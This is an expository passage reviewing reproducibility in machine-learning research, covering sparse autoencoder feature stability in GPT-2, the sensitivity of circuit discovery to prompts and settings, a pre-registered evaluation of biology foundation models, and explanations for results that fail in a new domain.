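Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that a feature can fail to reappear even when the autoencoders consistently recover the region of activation space it belongs to. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

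These figures can't be compared directly with the 30% for Llama. The closer equivalent is the average chance of finding a GPT-2 feature in another dictionary, which was about 75%, but the network, dictionary size and matching rule all differ. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) gives separate figures for features that pass a decoder-only rule and features that pass a stricter rule using both encoder and decoder. Reports of feature stability should specify which rule they use.

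Unstable features might arise, for example, when part of the activations varies within a plane. An autoencoder can represent every point in the plane with three features pointing 120 degrees apart. A second autoencoder could learn the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. Every feature would then have a best similarity of 0.5 and count as unmatched, although both autoencoders represent the plane equally well.

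Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time, while the 20 in the plane did so only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, they found that the main directions spanned by the unstable features in one dictionary also accounted well for the unstable features in others.

The GPT-2 result has to be judged against a high baseline because the subspace is large. The subspace's effective number of dimensions is about 60% of the total, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variation in randomly oriented features. The researchers also caution that their explanation may not cover every unstable feature.

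Removing a random set of unstable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, a ratio chosen to account for unstable features firing less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

Longer training reduced the instability, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. In an older type of autoencoder, fewer than 1% of features were unstable, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83% of their variance instead of 89% at similar sparsity.

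When the researchers gave GPT-2 random weights, few features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. For this reason, the abstract on the conference page for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a "null check". The check is useful, but passing it does not establish what a feature means. For example, a feature that detects the word "wait" could reappear in every dictionary and still have nothing to do with reasoning.

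A feature that fails the check isn't necessarily a false discovery either. One of Enkhbayar's features could predict sentiment well and still be missing from another dictionary, because that dictionary represents the same information with different features. His false discovery rate applies to associations within one dictionary, so a claim that the network itself contains 129 sentiment features would need evidence from several dictionaries.

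### How stable are circuits?

Researchers can get different results from a fixed network just by changing the prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for circuit discovery, which searches for the connections a network needs for a task.

A researcher can measure a connection's importance exactly by running the network on a normal prompt and an altered one. They then rerun the normal prompt with that connection's value taken from the altered run, and record how the output changes. Doing this for every connection in a large network takes too long. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the change from the difference between the connection's two values and the gradient of the output. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. The researcher averages each connection's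 estimates over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest effects.

In GPT-2 small, the exact importance of a connection typically varied between prompts by about half its average. When importance was estimated with EAP, the variation often exceeded the average. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce an error as large as the average importance to a tenth of that size, but connections close to the selection cutoff can still enter or leave the circuit after small changes in their scores.

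Méloux and colleagues ran their main experiments with EAP-IG on three models and three language tasks. They changed the prompts in three ways and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard similarity of their connections.

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard similarity | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
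| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

If two circuits had 100 connections each, a similarity of 0.561 would mean they shared about 72, and 0.790 would mean about 88. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. The error for paraphrases covers only two of the three tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the other errors.

Resampling changed the circuits more than new datasets did, which is surprising because resampling should roughly imitate drawing a fresh dataset of the same size. The datasets may have differed in size or content, or repeated prompts may affect the method in some other way. The figure of 0.561 is therefore an uncertain guide to how much a circuit would change in a real replication.

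Changing the analysis settings could have a larger effect. In one task, the model has to complete a date range with a later year. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, two combinations of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three (a Jaccard similarity of 0.086), yet their errors were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20.

A search could find different circuits on resampled datasets because several circuits can do the task, or because the scores are too noisy to identify the right one. Méloux and colleagues explain that instability alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

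### An evaluation with the labels fixed in advance

When results differ across seeds and datasets, researchers have some freedom to decide whether to call the replication a success. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (Shoeibi and Yousefi, 2026) removed most of that freedom by fixing the possible verdicts before the final test.

The study tested how well three neural networks for biology, Geneformer, scGPT and UCE, represent cells for a new task. The task was to predict the size of the overall response in other genes when the activity of one gene is reduced. The two datasets come from experiments that reduce one gene's activity at a time and measure this response. One uses RPE1 cells, a line from the retina, and the other uses K562 cells, a leukaemia line.

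Each predictor started with four numbers summarizing the change in gene activity. A small neural network then refined the prediction using the frozen representation. The strong baseline used the measured changes in more than 8,000 genes instead. One control replaced the representation with a random vector of the same length, and another assigned the real representations to the wrong interventions. No gene was targeted in both the training and test data.

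The researchers chose five seeds in advance. These changed the training of the small network and the random controls, but not the biological networks or the data split. The score was R², the share of the variation in response size that the predictor explains. They applied the following rules in order:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Invalid | The shuffled representation scores within 0.020 of the real one |
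| Strong replication | The real one beats the baseline by at least 0.020 and random numbers by at least 0.050, both on average and in at least 4 of 5 seeds |
| Capacity only, or ambiguous | Random numbers beat the baseline by at least 0.010 |
| Partial replication | None of the above, but the representation beats either the baseline or random numbers on average |
| No replication | Anything else |

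Shoeibi and Yousefi set these rules before testing Geneformer and later applied them unchanged to the other two networks. The result was partial replication for all three networks on both datasets.

| Network | Average gain over baseline, RPE1 | Seeds reaching 0.020 | Average gain over baseline, K562 | Seeds reaching 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | +0.005 | 1 of 5 | +0.029 | 3 of 5 |
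| scGPT | −0.019 | 1 of 5 | −0.022 | 0 of 5 |
| UCE | −0.005 | 1 of 5 | −0.079 | 0 of 5 |

Geneformer's small average gain on RPE1 depended on one seed. The gains across the five seeds were −0.006, −0.036, +0.011, +0.059 and −0.002. The largest came from a seed where the baseline did unusually badly, and without it the average would be −0.008. On K562, all five gains were positive, and the two that missed the threshold were +0.018 and +0.014.

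Requiring four successes from only five seeds is a coarse test, and other seeds could have changed the verdict. If the K562 gains were normally distributed with the observed mean and spread, a new set of five seeds would meet the requirement about two-thirds of the time.

The reported intervals do not include variation between seeds. For RPE1, resampling the test data while keeping the five trained predictors fixed gave a 95% interval of −0.006 to +0.016 for Geneformer's gain. An interval based on the variation between seeds would run from about −0.04 to +0.05, which includes the gain of 0.020 that the reported interval seems to rule out.

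#### What the fixed labels prevented

The fixed rules allowed only one verdict on Geneformer's results, which the researchers could otherwise have described in several ways. Geneformer beat random numbers by at least 0.050 in all five seeds on both datasets, so they could have called both replications successful. They could also have pointed out that its K562 interval, +0.017 to +0.044, excluded zero. Someone who expected Geneformer to fail could have emphasised that it missed the seed requirement twice.

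The plan for scGPT also specified which form of its input was primary. On K562, the result for the primary form was judged a "partial replication", and the result for a secondary form was judged "invalid". Because the researchers had decided these roles beforehand, they could not choose the more convenient result.

Fixed labels can still be misleading if they cover too wide a range of results. UCE scored 0.079 below the baseline on K562, but "partial replication" required it only to beat random numbers. These were easy to beat because they made predictions worse. On RPE1, the random numbers scored 0.068 below the four summary numbers alone, so even a representation that left predictions unchanged would have beaten them by more than 0.050. Geneformer's results are better evidence because it beat the summary numbers alone by 0.11 on RPE1 and 0.22 on K562.

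The two datasets also come from the same group of experiments, and the researchers could not rule out that the networks had seen these cells in training. The results therefore provide little evidence about other laboratories or methods. Kendiukhov studied the arrangement of genes rather than predictions about cells, so these results are not a replication of his findings.

### When a result fails in a new domain

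Several of Kendiukhov's signals were significant in immune tissue but not in lung. This could mean that the original results were false positives, that the lung tests had too little power, that the annotations fit lung poorly, or that the effects exist only in immune tissue. A partial conjunction test across the tissues could be non-significant in any of these cases.

A result may be significant in one dataset but not another because of low power rather than a real difference. Suppose a measure has an estimated gain of 0.05 in immune tissue and 0.01 in lung, both with a standard error of 0.015. The p-values are 0.0009 and 0.50, but the difference between the gains is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.021, which gives a p-value of 0.06. If the immune result was also the best of many, its gain is probably overestimated and the evidence for a difference is weaker still.

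The lung interval in this example, −0.02 to +0.04, rules out a gain of 0.05 but not one of 0.02. The test would detect a real gain of 0.02 only about 27% of the time. More independent lung data would narrow the interval.

Poor annotation can shrink a real effect however much data there is. Suppose a measure has a true AUROC of 0.60, but half of the recorded gene pairs regulate each other only in other tissues, and 1% of the unrecorded pairs are real. If these errors are unrelated to the measure's scores, the observed AUROC is

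0.5 + (0.60 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.50 − 0.01) = 0.549.

Almost all of the loss comes from recorded pairs that don't apply to the tissue. Missing pairs cause little loss here because they are a small share of the pairs counted as false, although a short list of known pairs also makes the estimate noisier.

A researcher could test this explanation by reducing the activity of transcription factors in lung cells and measuring which genes respond. An easier check would be to remove immune annotations at random until there were only as many as there are for lung. If the immune signal remained just as clear, a shortage of recorded pairs would probably not explain the failure in lung, though inaccurate pairs still could.

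A researcher can check for a false positive by repeating the test on new data from the original domain. H108 failed when it was repeated with more seeds in H109, which suggests that the original result was a false positive. But a successful repeat would not rule out a confound such as coexpression.

An effect that is truly specific to one domain should recur in new data from that domain and be absent from other domains, even when the tests there are precise and the annotations are good. Similarly, Meng and colleagues' extra training objective lowered reuse on the shapes dataset but raised it by 0.17 on average in nine pairs of networks trained on photographs. They attribute the reversal to whether the later tasks needed the information that training had preserved.

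| Explanation | New data from the original domain | Much more data from the new domain | Better annotations in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | Effect disappears | Estimate settles near zero | Still no effect |
| Low power | Effect remains, probably smaller | Effect appears | May help by adding known pairs |
| Poor annotation | Effect remains | Estimate stays too low | Effect appears |
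| Local effect | Effect remains | Estimate settles near zero | Still no effect |

More than one explanation can apply at once. For example, a search might exaggerate a small real effect in immune tissue, and the lung test might then be too weak to detect it. It is usually best to test new data from the original domain first, because if the effect disappears there, its absence elsewhere needs no separate explanation.
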